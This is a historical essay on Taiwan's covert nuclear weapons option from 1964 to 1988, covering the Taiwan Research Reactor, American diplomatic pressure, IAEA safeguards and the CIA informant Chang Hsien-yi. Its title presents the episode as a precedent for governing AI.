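# Taiwan's covert nuclear weapons program, its 1988 shutdown, and its use as a precedent for governing AI

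## How Taiwan pursued a nuclear weapons option, 1964–1973

From the mid-1960s until January 1988, Taiwan's military worked secretly, behind a civilian research program, towards being able to build nuclear weapons at short notice. It never built one. The United States, Taiwan's protector, forced a halt between 1976 and 1978 and a final shutdown in 1988, after Chang Hsien-yi left for America. Chang was deputy director of the laboratory where most of the work took place and an informant for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The episode is a test case for two ideas in the governance of artificial intelligence: that a protector can make a dependent ally give up a dangerous technology, and that people inside a secret program can expose it.

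Taiwan's government calls itself the Republic of China. Its Nationalist leaders, under Chiang Kai-shek, retreated to the island in 1949 after losing a civil war to the Communists, who founded the People's Republic of China on the mainland. Chiang regarded Taiwan as a temporary base. According to *In the Shadow of the Mushroom Cloud* (Chen, 2008), he made "returning to the mainland" the basic principle of his regime and repeatedly asked for American help with it, but Washington kept urging caution. The United States did protect Taiwan with a defence treaty, military aid and several thousand troops. It also intervened when Communist forces bombarded Nationalist-held islands just off the Chinese coast in 1954 and again in 1958.

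China tested its first nuclear device in October 1964. Within days Ray Cline, a senior CIA official who knew the Chiang family, was in Taipei to brief the leadership. According to the State Department's record of the meetings, *Memorandum for the Record* (1964), the foreign minister told Cline that the ordinary man in Taipei feared three small bombs could destroy the island's main cities, and would take little comfort from American retaliation after he was dead. Chiang said "we are the target". He expected America's European allies to hold it back from a nuclear reply, and he thought help would be useless anyway once Taiwan no longer existed.

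These doubts predated the Chinese bomb. Earlier in 1964, Cline had reported a feeling in Taipei that American support was "weak and waning". The years that followed gave Chiang better grounds for worry. Mike Weber, a former State Department employee, lists them in Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*: in 1969 the US Navy withdrew destroyers from the Taiwan Strait, in 1970 Washington cut annual military aid from $30 million to $7 million, and in February 1972 President Nixon went to Beijing and promised a "progressive reduction" of American forces on the island. Weber attributes the program's start to the threat from China and its persistence to fear of abandonment. This fits the timing well, but it is mostly an inference from the order of events, because very little of the Taiwanese record is open.

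### The Chungshan Institute and the Hsin Chu plan

The program's starting date is uncertain. Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son and later premier, told Taiwan's legislature in 1975 that nuclear weapons research had begun in 1958. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons* puts the program's launch after the Chinese nuclear test of October 1964. Accounts that rely on declassified American documents tend to start in 1966, when US embassies first noticed signs of the program. These dates probably mark early interest, an organised effort, and foreign detection, respectively.

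*New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr, 1999) collects American cables describing several signs from 1966 suggesting that Taiwan was seeking nuclear weapons. Taiwanese experts visited Israel, and US diplomats later learned that Taiwan had tried and failed to get nuclear materials there. Taiwan was also negotiating with the West German company Siemens for a reactor. When a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came to study sites for civilian power reactors, an official of the state power company asked it to look at a site for one more, and the military turned out to be behind the request. In June, Hsu Cho-yun, a history professor with good contacts in the security bureaucracy, told the US embassy that Chiang Kai-shek himself was the main force behind a weapons effort and that the military's research institute, the Chungshan Institute,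 was in charge of it.

The Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), which the Federation dates to 1965, was nominally a civilian laboratory for peaceful nuclear science. It shared a site and a security perimeter with the Chungshan Institute, about 43 kilometres southwest of Taipei. For the next two decades, most of the weapons-related work happened at INER, under military control.

The military's first plan, the Hsin Chu program, consisted of a reactor to turn uranium into plutonium, a chemical plant to separate the plutonium, and a plant to make the heavy water the reactor needed. Siemens estimated the cost at $120 million. The Ministry of Defense proposed to spend $12 million a year for twelve years.

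In the early summer of 1967, the document reached Wu Ta-you, a physicist whom Chiang had just called back from the United States to be his science adviser. *A Footnote to the History of Our Country's "Nuclear Energy" Policies*, Wu's account (Wu 1988), includes the report he wrote in reply. He recalled that several colleagues disliked the plan but kept quiet because they did not know what Chiang wanted. Wu objected that it would cost more than $140 or $150 million, at a time when the country's foreign exchange reserves were a few tens of millions. The ministry meant to send about a hundred students abroad each year, but Wu thought this would train them to operate plants that others had designed, not to design plants themselves. His main objection was that a plutonium plant under the Ministry of Defense, at an institute that also worked on rockets, would look like a bomb program to everybody,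 whatever it was called.

Wu also had strategic objections. He argued that Taiwan was too small to absorb a nuclear strike and hit back, and that having the bomb would alarm the enemy and make an attack more likely. Taiwan also had neither uranium nor long-range missiles, and he wrote that a bomb without a missile would be "like having cannonballs without a cannon". He published these objections only in 1988, as a note to the old report, so they may partly reflect hindsight.

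Chiang accepted the advice, all of it according to Wu, and the plan ended in August 1967. By 1968, people at the Chungshan Institute were calling Wu a national traitor.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) credits Wu with stopping one of Taiwan's most direct attempts at the bomb. The institute's later summary of a book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, says he tried "unsuccessfully" to slow the program down. Both descriptions are fair, since Wu stopped the plan to build a reactor and two other plants as a package, but Taiwan still pursued a weapons option. He recommended building the reactor alone, accepting IAEA terms for peaceful use, putting a civilian committee in charge, and returning to the other two plants later. He wanted to build up Taiwanese science and avoid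 alarming anyone, but his plan was also an excellent way to run a covert program, and it is close to what Taiwan then did. The head of the Chungshan Institute, General Tang Chun-po, even got a seat on the civilian committee. Wu wrote that his one regret was that his words had "no impact on the actual development that followed".

(Tang's own views are a puzzle. Hsu told the embassy in 1966 that Tang considered a nuclear weapons project "impractical". Five years later an American diplomat in Taipei named Tang and Chiang Ching-kuo as the only two people in the government who had favoured the Siemens reactor. Either Tang changed his mind or one of the informants was wrong.)

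### From reactor to plutonium

The choice of reactor mattered because some reactors are much better suited to a weapons program than others. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, with less than one percent uranium-235, which can. When uranium-235 atoms split, they release neutrons. Some of these neutrons split more atoms and keep the reactor running, while others are absorbed by uranium-238 and turn it into plutonium, which can be used as the explosive material in a bomb. Every reactor that burns uranium therefore makes some bomb material as a by-product.

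Most nuclear power stations use ordinary water to slow neutrons down. Ordinary water absorbs too many of them for a reactor to run on natural uranium, so these stations need uranium enriched in uranium-235, which Taiwan had to buy from the United States. Heavy water, a rarer form of water, absorbs far fewer neutrons, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium. It also produces a lot of plutonium for its size.

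The plutonium is not yet usable in a weapon because it is still inside the used fuel, mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste. A country with a reactor also needs a way to separate the plutonium chemically behind heavy shielding, a step called reprocessing.

The power company wanted ordinary-water reactors for electricity, while the Chungshan Institute wanted heavy-water reactors. In 1969 the Taiwanese cabinet settled their long quarrel by giving both what they wanted. The power company later bought its power reactors, and Canada supplied INER with the Taiwan Research Reactor (TRR), a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor too small to generate electricity. Construction began in September 1969, and the reactor was running by April 1973. It was the same model as the Canadian reactor that India used to make the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974.

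American officials disagreed about how much plutonium the TRR could produce. State Department scientists, whose views appear in the department's *Reported ROC Nuclear Weapons Development Program* (1973), estimated that the reactor would need a year at full capacity to make enough for one test weapon, while CIA analysts had estimated enough for two weapons a year. More importantly, the scientists added that none of the plutonium would be usable without reprocessing, and that running the reactor continuously at full power would be hard to pass off as research, which needs full power for only a few hours at a time.

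Each part of the program had a plausible peaceful explanation. The TRR and the "hot laboratory", a small shielded facility for handling used fuel, could be explained as research facilities. A fuel plant would supply the TRR, though Burr notes that it could produce twice as much fuel as the reactor needed. Officials presented reprocessing as a way to secure fuel for Taiwan's future power stations. A country with a growing nuclear power industry also needs trained people, which could explain why young scientists went abroad for training, including Chang Hsien-yi, who studied in the United States.

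The way the program's parts fitted together exposed its cover. In February 1973 the US embassy reported that the Taiwanese considered the TRR "a military secret", that an admiral at the Chungshan Institute directly controlled it, and that Chinese and foreigners alike were talking about the reactor's lack of any research program. The embassy also learned that the hot laboratory was really a pilot reprocessing plant that could produce a few grams of plutonium a year. A month later, a Taiwanese atomic energy official told the Americans that it would make about 300 grams, well short of the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

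### Inspections for a country without a seat

The IAEA applied safeguards to the TRR under an agreement that took effect on 13 October 1969 (IAEA, *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement*, 1969). These safeguards used accounting, inspection and surveillance to check that nobody diverted nuclear material to weapons. A further agreement between the IAEA, Taiwan and the United States covered Taiwan's nuclear cooperation with the Americans.

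On 25 October 1971, the UN General Assembly gave Beijing the China seat that the Republic of China on Taiwan had held. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA the same year. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. But the agency's governors would not approve any new agreement with a government that most of them no longer recognised, so inspectors had to continue discreetly under the old ones. Aninoiu, a Romanian diplomat, reported that the agency was willing to inspect Taiwan "in a tacit manner" while keeping Beijing informed of the details.

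The State Department's *ROC Nuclear Intentions* (1973) pointed out that the TRR deal contained no provision for Canada to take over inspections if the IAEA stopped them. Beijing was pressing the agency to cut its remaining ties with Taiwan. If Beijing had succeeded, a plutonium-producing reactor on an island that China claimed would have had no international inspectors.

### An option instead of a bomb

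Months after Nixon's trip to Beijing, the State Department asked the CIA for a formal assessment of Taiwan's nuclear intentions. Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, summarises the resulting Special National Intelligence Estimate of November 1972. The analysts concluded that Taipei's "present intention" was to become able to build and test a nuclear device. They judged that the TRR could supply plutonium for two weapons a year, but that technical limits made a deliverable weapon unlikely before 1978. They expected Taiwan to "keep its weapons option open" but doubted it would test a device, or build and stockpile untested ones.

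These judgements are consistent because a government can work towards being able to test a bomb without meaning to test one. It would then have a *weapons option*, the ability to build a weapon soon after deciding to, rather than a weapon. William Thomas, an American diplomat in Taipei, had drawn the same distinction in *GRC's Atomic Weapons Program* (Thomas, 1971), writing that the government had "no active intent" to construct a nuclear weapon but did intend to become able to make one. He thought that would take at least five years, and probably much longer, because the Chungshan Institute had money, modern equipment and well-trained staff but almost no direction.

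State Department analysts did not go even that far. They wrote in March 1973 that Taiwan probably had no organised weapons program, and that some senior officials wanted a weapons option while others opposed any step towards weapons. Part of their evidence was that the American science attaché, who often visited the Chungshan Institute, had seen no sign of a program. The attaché was almost certainly Bruce Billings, and Thomas's letter was also based on a conversation with Billings, so two of the more reassuring American assessments drew on one man's impressions. The Canadian reactor was a heavy-water type, like the Siemens design that Wu had opposed, but Thomas's letter describes it as a boiling-water reactor, "more generally useful" than the Siemens one.

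For Chiang's government, an option had clear advantages over a bomb. Taiwan could not test a weapon, because the island is too small for an underground explosion and a test at sea was politically impossible. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the program's leaders decided early on to do without a full-scale test. Getting caught would also have been dangerous. The 1972 estimate predicted that an open bomb program would alienate Japan and the United States, and perhaps provoke the Chinese attack it was supposed to deter. Taiwan depended on the United States for both its security and the enriched uranium for its power stations. An option avoided most of these problems, at least on paper. Each facility was defensible on its own, no single step amounted to building a weapon, and Taiwanese officials could truthfully deny having a bomb.

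A secret option could not deter Beijing. To do that, Taiwan would have had to announce a weapon, which would have brought on all the dangers that secrecy was meant to avoid. Albright and Stricker found little sign that anyone in Taipei had thought this through; the leadership seems to have assumed that declaring a bomb would be enough to stop an attack. The option's value also depended on how quickly Taiwan could build a weapon. In 1973 Taiwan had a reactor that made plutonium and a hot laboratory that could extract it by the gram. For a usable option it needed a much larger reprocessing plant, which it was already trying to buy in West Germany.

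## American pressure and the first halt, 1973–1979

The West German sale collapsed within three months of Washington hearing about it. In November 1972 a West German diplomat asked the State Department whether existing safeguards would cover the parts and designs that the company Uhde wanted to sell to Taiwan. Van Doren (1972), an arms control official, made the fullest American case against the reprocessing plant in *Background Materials on US Policy Toward a ROC Reprocessing Plant*. He argued that it made no economic sense because Taiwan's power stations would have no used fuel to reprocess until 1978. He also warned that it would let Taiwan extract plutonium on its own soil, and that the first four power reactors alone would produce enough plutonium, though of an inferior grade, for more than 50 weapons a year. Beijing would also gain the plant if it ever took the island.

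In January 1973 the State Department told its ambassadors in Bonn, Brussels and Taipei to protest. Taiwanese officials described the plant as small, but the Americans had information that it could handle fifty tons of fuel a year. Foreign Minister Shen Chang-huan said his government only wanted a dependable fuel supply. The American ambassador answered that a marginal plant could put Taiwan's nuclear power industry at risk. On 7 February the Americans learned that the West German foreign ministry had pressed Uhde into backing out, and the next day Shen told them Taiwan had decided not to buy. Burr leaves open whether Taipei had given in or had no seller left. A supplier's refusal blocks a sale whether or not the buyer has changed its mind, and Taiwan apparently hadn't. By October it was talking to Belgian and French companies about the same kind of plant.

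An American study team went to Taiwan that November. The State Department had proposed the visit in March as a way to plan future nuclear cooperation, and Victor Cheng, the secretary general of Taiwan's atomic energy agency, had welcomed it. Privately, American officials also wanted to find out who belonged to the "coterie" that favoured nuclear weapons. According to the State Department's *ROC Nuclear Energy Plans* (1973), an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission had already told Cheng in August that the commission had "very serious problems" with a Taiwanese reprocessing plant, even one built after 1985.

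The team told Shen it had seen hints that some people in his government wanted reprocessing to keep a military option open, and warned him that American nuclear cooperation was at stake. Shen replied that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea. William Gleysteen, the US embassy's second-in-command and a member of the team, would not guarantee that this was true. He advised Washington to go directly to Premier Chiang Ching-kuo if anything else suspicious turned up.

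### A promise in writing

India's nuclear test in May 1974 made American officials more worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. That summer the United States withdrew its own nuclear weapons from Taiwan, as part of a commitment to Beijing to reduce American forces there. By the autumn CIA analysts had concluded that Taipei ran its program "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could build a device in about five years.

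In mid-1976 American embassies reported that Taiwan was again negotiating for a reprocessing plant. Rudolf Rometsch, the head of IAEA safeguards, inspected the TRR, and his findings raised fears of secret reprocessing. He then spoke to a reporter from the *Washington Post*, which ran a story with a headline about Taiwan reprocessing nuclear fuel. Rometsch said he had only suggested that this could happen eventually. Shen dismissed the story but hedged his denial.

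In September the Ford administration delivered a formal diplomatic protest. The State Department believed it had "conclusive evidence" that INER was secretly trying to acquire reprocessing technology, and it insisted that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan. On 12 September the Taiwanese government promised in writing that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". The American ambassador, Leonard Unger, then met Chiang, who was evasive at first but gave the assurance Unger wanted. A few days later Chiang's cabinet publicly declared that it had no intention of developing nuclear weapons or obtaining reprocessing technology.

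The State Department had told Unger not to express satisfaction with any assurance he got. When he told Chiang that the monitoring would continue, Chiang offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear program. The offer may have been sincere, or it may have been a shrewd way to appear open. Unger disliked it, partly because it would imply that the IAEA's inspectors were not good enough. But he used it to suggest regular visits by American expert teams, which did more to slow the program than the promise did.

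By November, Unger had doubts about the promise. He told James Shen, Taiwan's ambassador in Washington, that there were signs that Taiwan still planned to reprocess. According to the State Department, Shen answered that Taiwan "would be stupid" to try it after giving its word. In January 1977, Washington learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing technology.

### The fuel pond and the secret agreement

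An American team inspected INER that same month and told its leaders that the United States was becoming stricter about certain kinds of nuclear research. The embassy reported that the leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes".

Someone, most likely an IAEA inspector, then found an exit port in the TRR's fuel pond that the safeguards did not cover. Used fuel cools in this pool of water after it leaves the reactor, and safeguards there depend on counting the fuel and watching every way out. INER could in principle have removed fuel through the port for secret reprocessing without the inspectors seeing. Burr (2007), in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case*, writes that Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to conceal the port. The inspectors had found no missing fuel. They blamed the problem on Taiwan's lack of cooperation rather than on the safeguards, although safeguards are supposed to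 work on countries that don't cooperate. Still, the Institute for Science and International Security gives the IAEA much of the credit for uncovering Taiwan's activities in the 1970s. Taiwan volunteered little about its plutonium facilities, so the agency set out to inspect all of the island's nuclear facilities and put more cameras at the TRR.

The American team concluded that much of INER's work had "far greater relevance to a nuclear explosive research program" than to nuclear power. The new Carter administration therefore wanted more than another pledge about reprocessing. On 28 March 1977 Unger read Chiang a list of demands and left him a copy. Washington even supplied a draft of the reply it wanted. Under the terms it sought, Taiwan would:

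- stop the TRR until the two governments agreed on its used fuel, its safeguards and its research program;
- end all work on separating plutonium, enriching uranium or producing heavy water, and convert the facilities involved to other uses;
- transfer all its plutonium to the United States;
- place every present and future nuclear facility under its cooperation agreement with the United States, which allowed only civilian uses;
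- give up any other activity that the United States, after consultation, judged useful for a nuclear explosive;
- give American officials unlimited and continuing access to all its nuclear facilities.

Taiwan replied on 12 April. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the embassy described the reply as full acceptance with one minor exception, about notifying the IAEA that the TRR had stopped. The exchange of notes was a formal agreement, which both governments kept secret. At the end of April, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski reported to Carter that INER had orders to end its heavy-water project and close the hot laboratory, and Carter wrote "Good" in the margin.

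Taiwan did most of what it had promised. By early May it had cancelled its reprocessing deal, closed the hot laboratory and stopped the TRR. Unger judged that its leaders were making an honest though reluctant effort. Only a few people at INER knew why the reactor was idle. The others had heard that it was down for routine maintenance, and Cheng worried that they would become suspicious if it stayed down too long.

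In December 1977, the State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977) set out Washington's terms for restarting the reactor. Taiwan would pay to ship all the used fuel to a site chosen by the United States. Until then, the IAEA would measure the fuel in the pond, watch workers move it into dry storage and seal each storage location. The pond could hold only about 50 used fuel elements at a time, a quarter of the reactor's load. If research showed it was feasible, INER would also convert the TRR to uranium enriched to about 20 percent, which contains less uranium-238 and so yields less plutonium. Meanwhile, the reactor could run on natural uranium for up to two years. It restarted in 1978.

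### Lasers and the president's word

Another American team came in July 1978, particularly interested in the Chungshan Institute, which General Tang still ran. Tang did not want the team there and did not support his government's statements against nuclear weapons. The team found signs of work related to laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. The method uses light that uranium-235 atoms absorb and uranium-238 atoms do not, so a machine can separate the two. Sufficiently enriched uranium can fuel a bomb, as plutonium can, so this was a possible route to a weapon that needed neither the TRR nor a reprocessing plant.

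The resulting demarche appears in the State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978), which the government declassified only in 2015. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Chiang that Washington did not think anyone had deliberately tried to get around the 1977 agreement, because it had been unclear whether laser work was acceptable. But he doubted whether he could support an export licence for Taiwan's fifth and sixth power reactors, and wrote that one more doubtful case would "require consideration of termination of nuclear exports". Unger's talking points included a demand that all laser separation work stop and a complaint that after 15 months INER had still not converted a laboratory designed to produce plutonium metal, the form used in bombs.

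Chiang, by now president, received Unger on 8 September and was angrier than Unger had ever seen him. He said the Americans "should take the President's word" and complained that they were treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate" because its vulnerability and unique relationship with the United States allowed them to. He refused to discuss Vance's letter, but answered it within a week with his most categorical denial yet. He wrote that his government was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production, and had "no intention whatsoever to develop nuclear weapons or a nuclear device".

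### What Washington could withhold

Chiang's complaint was also a fair explanation of why he gave in. Taiwan's power reactors needed American fuel, and in 1978 Carter had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which let his administration suspend nuclear exports to any government that broke its IAEA safeguards or its cooperation agreement with the United States.

Taiwan could not easily have switched suppliers. Because no new IAEA agreements were possible, other exporters had to supply it under the existing agreement between Taiwan, the agency and the United States. When West German companies wanted a share of Taiwan's reactor business in 1980, American officials drew up the conditions. Washington would have to approve the West German items, and Taiwan's non-proliferation promises to the United States would have to cover them. This arrangement, which Burr describes as a technical problem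 of safeguards, also gave Washington something close to a veto over Taiwan's other suppliers.

American officials' written threats were mostly about nuclear trade, but Chiang knew that Taiwan also relied on the United States for weapons and protection. The Institute for Science and International Security describes his choice as one between relying on America and acting alone, which would leave Taiwan without reactor fuel or critical imports for its defence and civil industries, and in a worse position against China. Burr suggests that secrecy also made it easier for Chiang to give in because, although an autocrat, he had less reason to worry about public opinion when nobody outside the two governments knew how much he had conceded.

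Washington pressed Taiwan this hard largely because of China. Burr attributes the Nixon and Ford administrations' efforts to their determination to improve relations with Beijing. A Taiwanese bomb could have wrecked those relations or drawn the United States into a war over the island. In October 1976 an Australian diplomat told Han Hsu, of China's liaison office in Washington, that the Americans had just acted vigorously against Taiwan's program. According to a State Department official's record (Levin, in *PRC LO Comment on Taiwan Nuclear Development*), Han accused the United States of helping the program and said Beijing would hold it responsible if Taiwan got nuclear weapons. Carter also cared about proliferation for its own sake. But the opening to China was a main reason for American pressure, and it was also a main reason Taiwan wanted a weapons option.

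### What the inspectors could not establish

Few governments have given another country's inspectors as much access as Taiwan gave the Americans, but the access did not settle what Taiwan was doing. Around September 1978 Joseph Hayes, a State Department intelligence analyst, prepared a briefing for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had to decide on the export licence. He had "no evidence" of a weapons program or of attempts to make bomb material, though he thought some of INER's projects needed close scrutiny. That same year, according to the National Security Archive, the US embassy concluded that Taiwan was keeping its weapons option open.

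Both could be true, because having the option to build a weapon is different from having a program to build one. Inspectors can count fuel and examine equipment at the sites they know about, but they cannot see what a trained chemist intends to do in five years. The 1978 team admitted that it could not rule out similar work elsewhere in Taiwan. Weapon design is even harder to detect, because much of it requires computers and ordinary explosives instead of nuclear material. Albright and Stricker found that the 1977 agreement forced a temporary halt to secret work of this kind. If so, Hayes may have been right about 1978 but missed the work that had been halted.

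### Why the halt did not last

The 1977 agreement had gaps, which American officials tended to notice only after Taiwanese scientists had. It obliged Taiwan to end "the development of uranium enrichment and heavy-water-production capabilities", but did not define when research became a capability. Vance's staff conceded that some laser work might fall in a grey area, then declared all of it off limits. Reprocessing raised a similar problem. Chemists who study how reactor fuel behaves have to dissolve samples of it, which is also the first step in reprocessing. In December 1977 the two governments still had not agreed on how to distinguish the two, so Washington asked INER to hold off on such studies until they had.

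The reactor also changed little. The State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program* covers five years of meetings on changing its fuel and removing the used fuel from Taiwan. In October 1980 INER criticised the American conversion plan and proposed a partial conversion instead. Taiwan first agreed to a plan in writing in June 1982. The American team that visited that September to check on progress did not raise the return of the used fuel.

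The United States had closed a laboratory and stopped a purchase, but INER and the Chungshan Institute kept their skilled staff. In May 1977 Unger heard rumours of discontent among the nuclear leadership and urged Washington to treat Cheng well to strengthen the moderates. He may have been right, but this meant relying on one faction to restrain another. The penalties for getting caught were also light. After each confrontation Chiang's government made a new promise, and American nuclear cooperation continued. The longest-lasting penalty was a reactor shutdown of perhaps a year.

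Above all, Taiwan now had more reason to want the option. In February 1977 Unger had pointed out that Washington would eventually break relations with Taipei, and that this would probably affect what Taiwan did. In December 1978 Carter announced that the United States would recognise Beijing, giving Chiang only a few hours' notice. Washington stopped recognising Chiang's government in January 1979, and a nominally private office, the American Institute in Taiwan, replaced the embassy. The defence treaty was to lapse at the end of that year, and with it the United States' treaty obligation to defend the island. The United States still had leverage because it kept selling arms to Taiwan.

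In January 1979, weeks before it closed, the American embassy reported that some Taiwanese officials wanted to leave their nuclear options ambiguous. At a defence symposium, a senior official had argued for developing nuclear weapons, telling those present, "We need not keep the promise strictly and suffer." Many of them opposed him. When an American team visited in May, INER's staff were highly cooperative, and the team apparently found no suspicious research.

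## The revived program, Chang's disclosures and the 1988 shutdown

Work resumed after the halt of the late 1970s, and much of it was harder for inspectors to detect. Chang Hsien-yi returned to Taiwan in 1977 with a doctorate in nuclear engineering from the University of Tennessee. *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Cheung's 2025 CNN interview with Chang, reports that he led the development of computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions at INER. The Institute for Science and International Security describes a "largely virtual program" that combined such simulations with tests of ordinary high explosives, neither of which gave inspectors any nuclear fuel to count.

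David Ho, who ran INER's computing laboratory and reported to Chang, later wrote a book about the program. According to *核彈MIT*, Thinking Taiwan's review of the book, Taiwan wanted to imitate Israel, which had relied on simulation and so avoided the reprisals that a test explosion would have brought.

In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, chief of the general staff, reportedly ordered INER to become able to produce nuclear weapons within three to six months. Taiwan's military thought it could hold out no longer than that against a Chinese attack. The deadline suggests that scientists would start building weapons when the war began and finish before the island fell, which assumed that INER could still work after months of bombardment. Albright and Stricker report the order in their book, which draws on long interviews with Chang, according to the publisher's description at Barnes & Noble.

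Chang has also described how Taiwan meant to deliver a bomb. In Lo and Chung's *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, he says that a Taiwanese-built fighter would have carried it in a fuel tank, and that the pilot would have been unmarried and unaware of what was on board. The United States had stopped Taiwan from building suitable missiles but had unintentionally helped it develop the fighter. This was still only a plan, and Ho believed that Taiwan had no means of delivering a bomb. He came to fear that the military would set one off on the island to stop an invasion.

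### How close Taiwan came

*Taiwan Research Reactor (TRR) Spent Fuel*, a State Department memorandum from March 1986 (Negroponte, 1986), reported about 2,000 used fuel rods in storage, with the TRR adding 180 a year. The department had cautiously estimated in 1973 that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for one test weapon per year at full power, so the rods probably held enough for several bombs. Taiwan had agreed in 1982 to let the United States take all the spent fuel, but the two sides had settled only about $20 million of the project's $100 million cost. Negroponte, who worked on scientific and environmental affairs and may not have known what the CIA knew, nevertheless thought the safeguards adequate and described the wider talks as "very upbeat".

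Taiwan still needed a way to separate the plutonium. The Institute for Science and International Security says Taiwan was secretly building a fairly large plant to do so, and according to Thinking Taiwan, work on a facility with several hot cells began in 1987. When American officials visited after Chang's departure, they found a hot cell facility, but Burr writes that the Taiwanese "had not yet separated any plutonium".

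Estimates of how close Taiwan came to a bomb differ partly because they measure different things. The BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*, a 2017 interview with Chang, puts Taiwan one or two years away. Hau's three to six months was the target time for building a weapon after a decision to do so, once the plant and everything else were ready. Burr also mentions a Taiwanese military official's claim that the country had achieved a controlled nuclear reaction by about 1988, but every working reactor produces one, and the TRR had done so since 1973. Taiwan had expertise, used fuel and an unfinished plant, but it had no weapon and, as far as anyone has shown, not enough separated plutonium to make one.

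### Chang and the CIA

Chang joined the Chungshan Institute as an army captain in 1967 and later trained at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a nuclear laboratory in Tennessee. He told Cheung that the Taiwanese students sent to America all knew they were there to learn skills for weapons development, although nobody had put it in writing. In 1969 or 1970 a man telephoned him, said he worked for a company interested in nuclear power, and offered him lunch. Chang declined because he had a "mission-oriented assignment". He learned only years later that the caller was from the CIA.

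The agency approached Chang again when he visited the United States in 1980, and this time he agreed to talk. It gave him a thorough lie-detector test to make sure he was not a double agent, and then occasional tasks. In 1984 he became an informant. Every few months he met a case officer called "Mark" at safehouses around Taipei, including a flat near the Shilin night market. Mark asked him to confirm intelligence, report on INER's recent projects and photograph sensitive documents. According to Lo and Chung, Chang and Mark mostly discussed what the government was buying for the program and what officials said in meetings.

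Sources differ on when Chang became a CIA informant. Lo and Chung, who drew on a book of interviews with Chang by the historian Chen Yi-shen, put the CIA's contact in 1982. The publisher of Albright and Stricker's book says Chang informed for six years, which also points to 1982. Cheung's dates of 1980 and 1984 come from an interview with Chang about forty years later. Chang may have become an informant gradually, which could explain why the dates differ.

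His motives are also hard to date. The BBC reports that he began to question the program after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, but by then he had been informing for at least two years. The accident can only have strengthened doubts he already had, as Cheung describes.

Albright and Stricker found that Chang was not the American source of the 1970s, though many people have assumed he was. The United States therefore probably had at least one other spy at the time. In March 1988 a Taiwanese legislator, Chao Shao-kang, similarly said that another member of INER's scientific staff had revealed a reprocessing facility to the Americans about ten years earlier. If so, Chang played no part in bringing about the American pressure of 1976–1978, and the CIA had already penetrated INER without him.

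### January 1988

Three months before he disappeared, Chang made one more trip to America. Tung (童, 2026), in *台灣核彈* ("Taiwan's nuclear bomb"), writes that Chang wanted to discuss shipping the used fuel there. INER's director, Chou Jen-chang, thought the trip unnecessary and agreed only when the Americans formally intervened. The fuel talks did take place. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014) lists State Department papers about them from that autumn and a draft agreement on the next phase dated 7 January 1988.

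On 8 January, Chang's wife Betty flew to Tokyo with their children for what she thought was a holiday. (Tung says the eldest daughter stayed in Taiwan, but the BBC, which interviewed the couple, reports that all three children went.) Taiwanese military officials needed permission to leave the island, and on 9 January Chang left on a false passport from the CIA, flying from Kaohsiung in southern Taiwan to Seattle via Hong Kong. In Tokyo a woman handed Betty a letter in which Chang told her she would never go back to Taiwan. She and the children joined him in Seattle, and the family later moved to a safe house in Virginia.

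Other accounts date his departure differently. A 2017 Taipei Times commentary implies 10 January, and Thinking Taiwan's review of Ho's book says December 1987. The couple's own dates are the most specific and fit Burr's "early January".

Chiang Ching-kuo died on 13 January, and Lee Teng-hui became president. Within days, according to Taiwan's public broadcaster PTS, officials from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission were at the Chungshan Institute. David Dean, the head of the American Institute in Taiwan's Taipei office, brought Lee a document to sign. PTS repeats the journalist Tim Weiner's story that President Reagan gave Dean a week to get the signature and told him not to come home without it. Hau wrote in his published diary that the agreement left no room for negotiation.

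Lee signed what Burr describes as a memorandum renouncing nuclear weapons research. Weber, in Thinking Taiwan, describes written guarantees from Lee to Reagan that Taiwan would shut down the TRR, convert it to an ordinary-water reactor and ship its heavy water to the United States. The exact day is unclear, but the BBC says Washington got what it wanted within a month. Lee had just taken office, and Washington could still withhold reactor fuel and arms, the same leverage that had swayed Chiang Ching-kuo a decade earlier.

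Chang left four days before Chiang died, so the death cannot have prompted Chang's removal, although Cheung writes that the Reagan administration seized the opportunity it created. Albright and Stricker date the decision to end the program to 1987, when Chiang's health was visibly failing and Taiwan was moving from martial law towards elections. They say American officials feared that Hau would try to seize control of the government and order nuclear weapons to be built.

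### Fifty trucks of concrete

This time the TRR closed for good. Fifty trucks filled the secret reprocessing plant with concrete, using most of the island's production for the day. The rest can be roughly dated from the National Archives list, which includes a March paper on decommissioning the TRR, several from May and June on heavy-water shipments, and others from October on visits to the Chungshan Institute. Farley (2019), in *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*, writes that by late 1988 the United States no longer had significant concerns. Removing the used fuel took longer. Albright and Stricker say that the "vast bulk" of it left within a few years, but Ho says some rods are still at the site.

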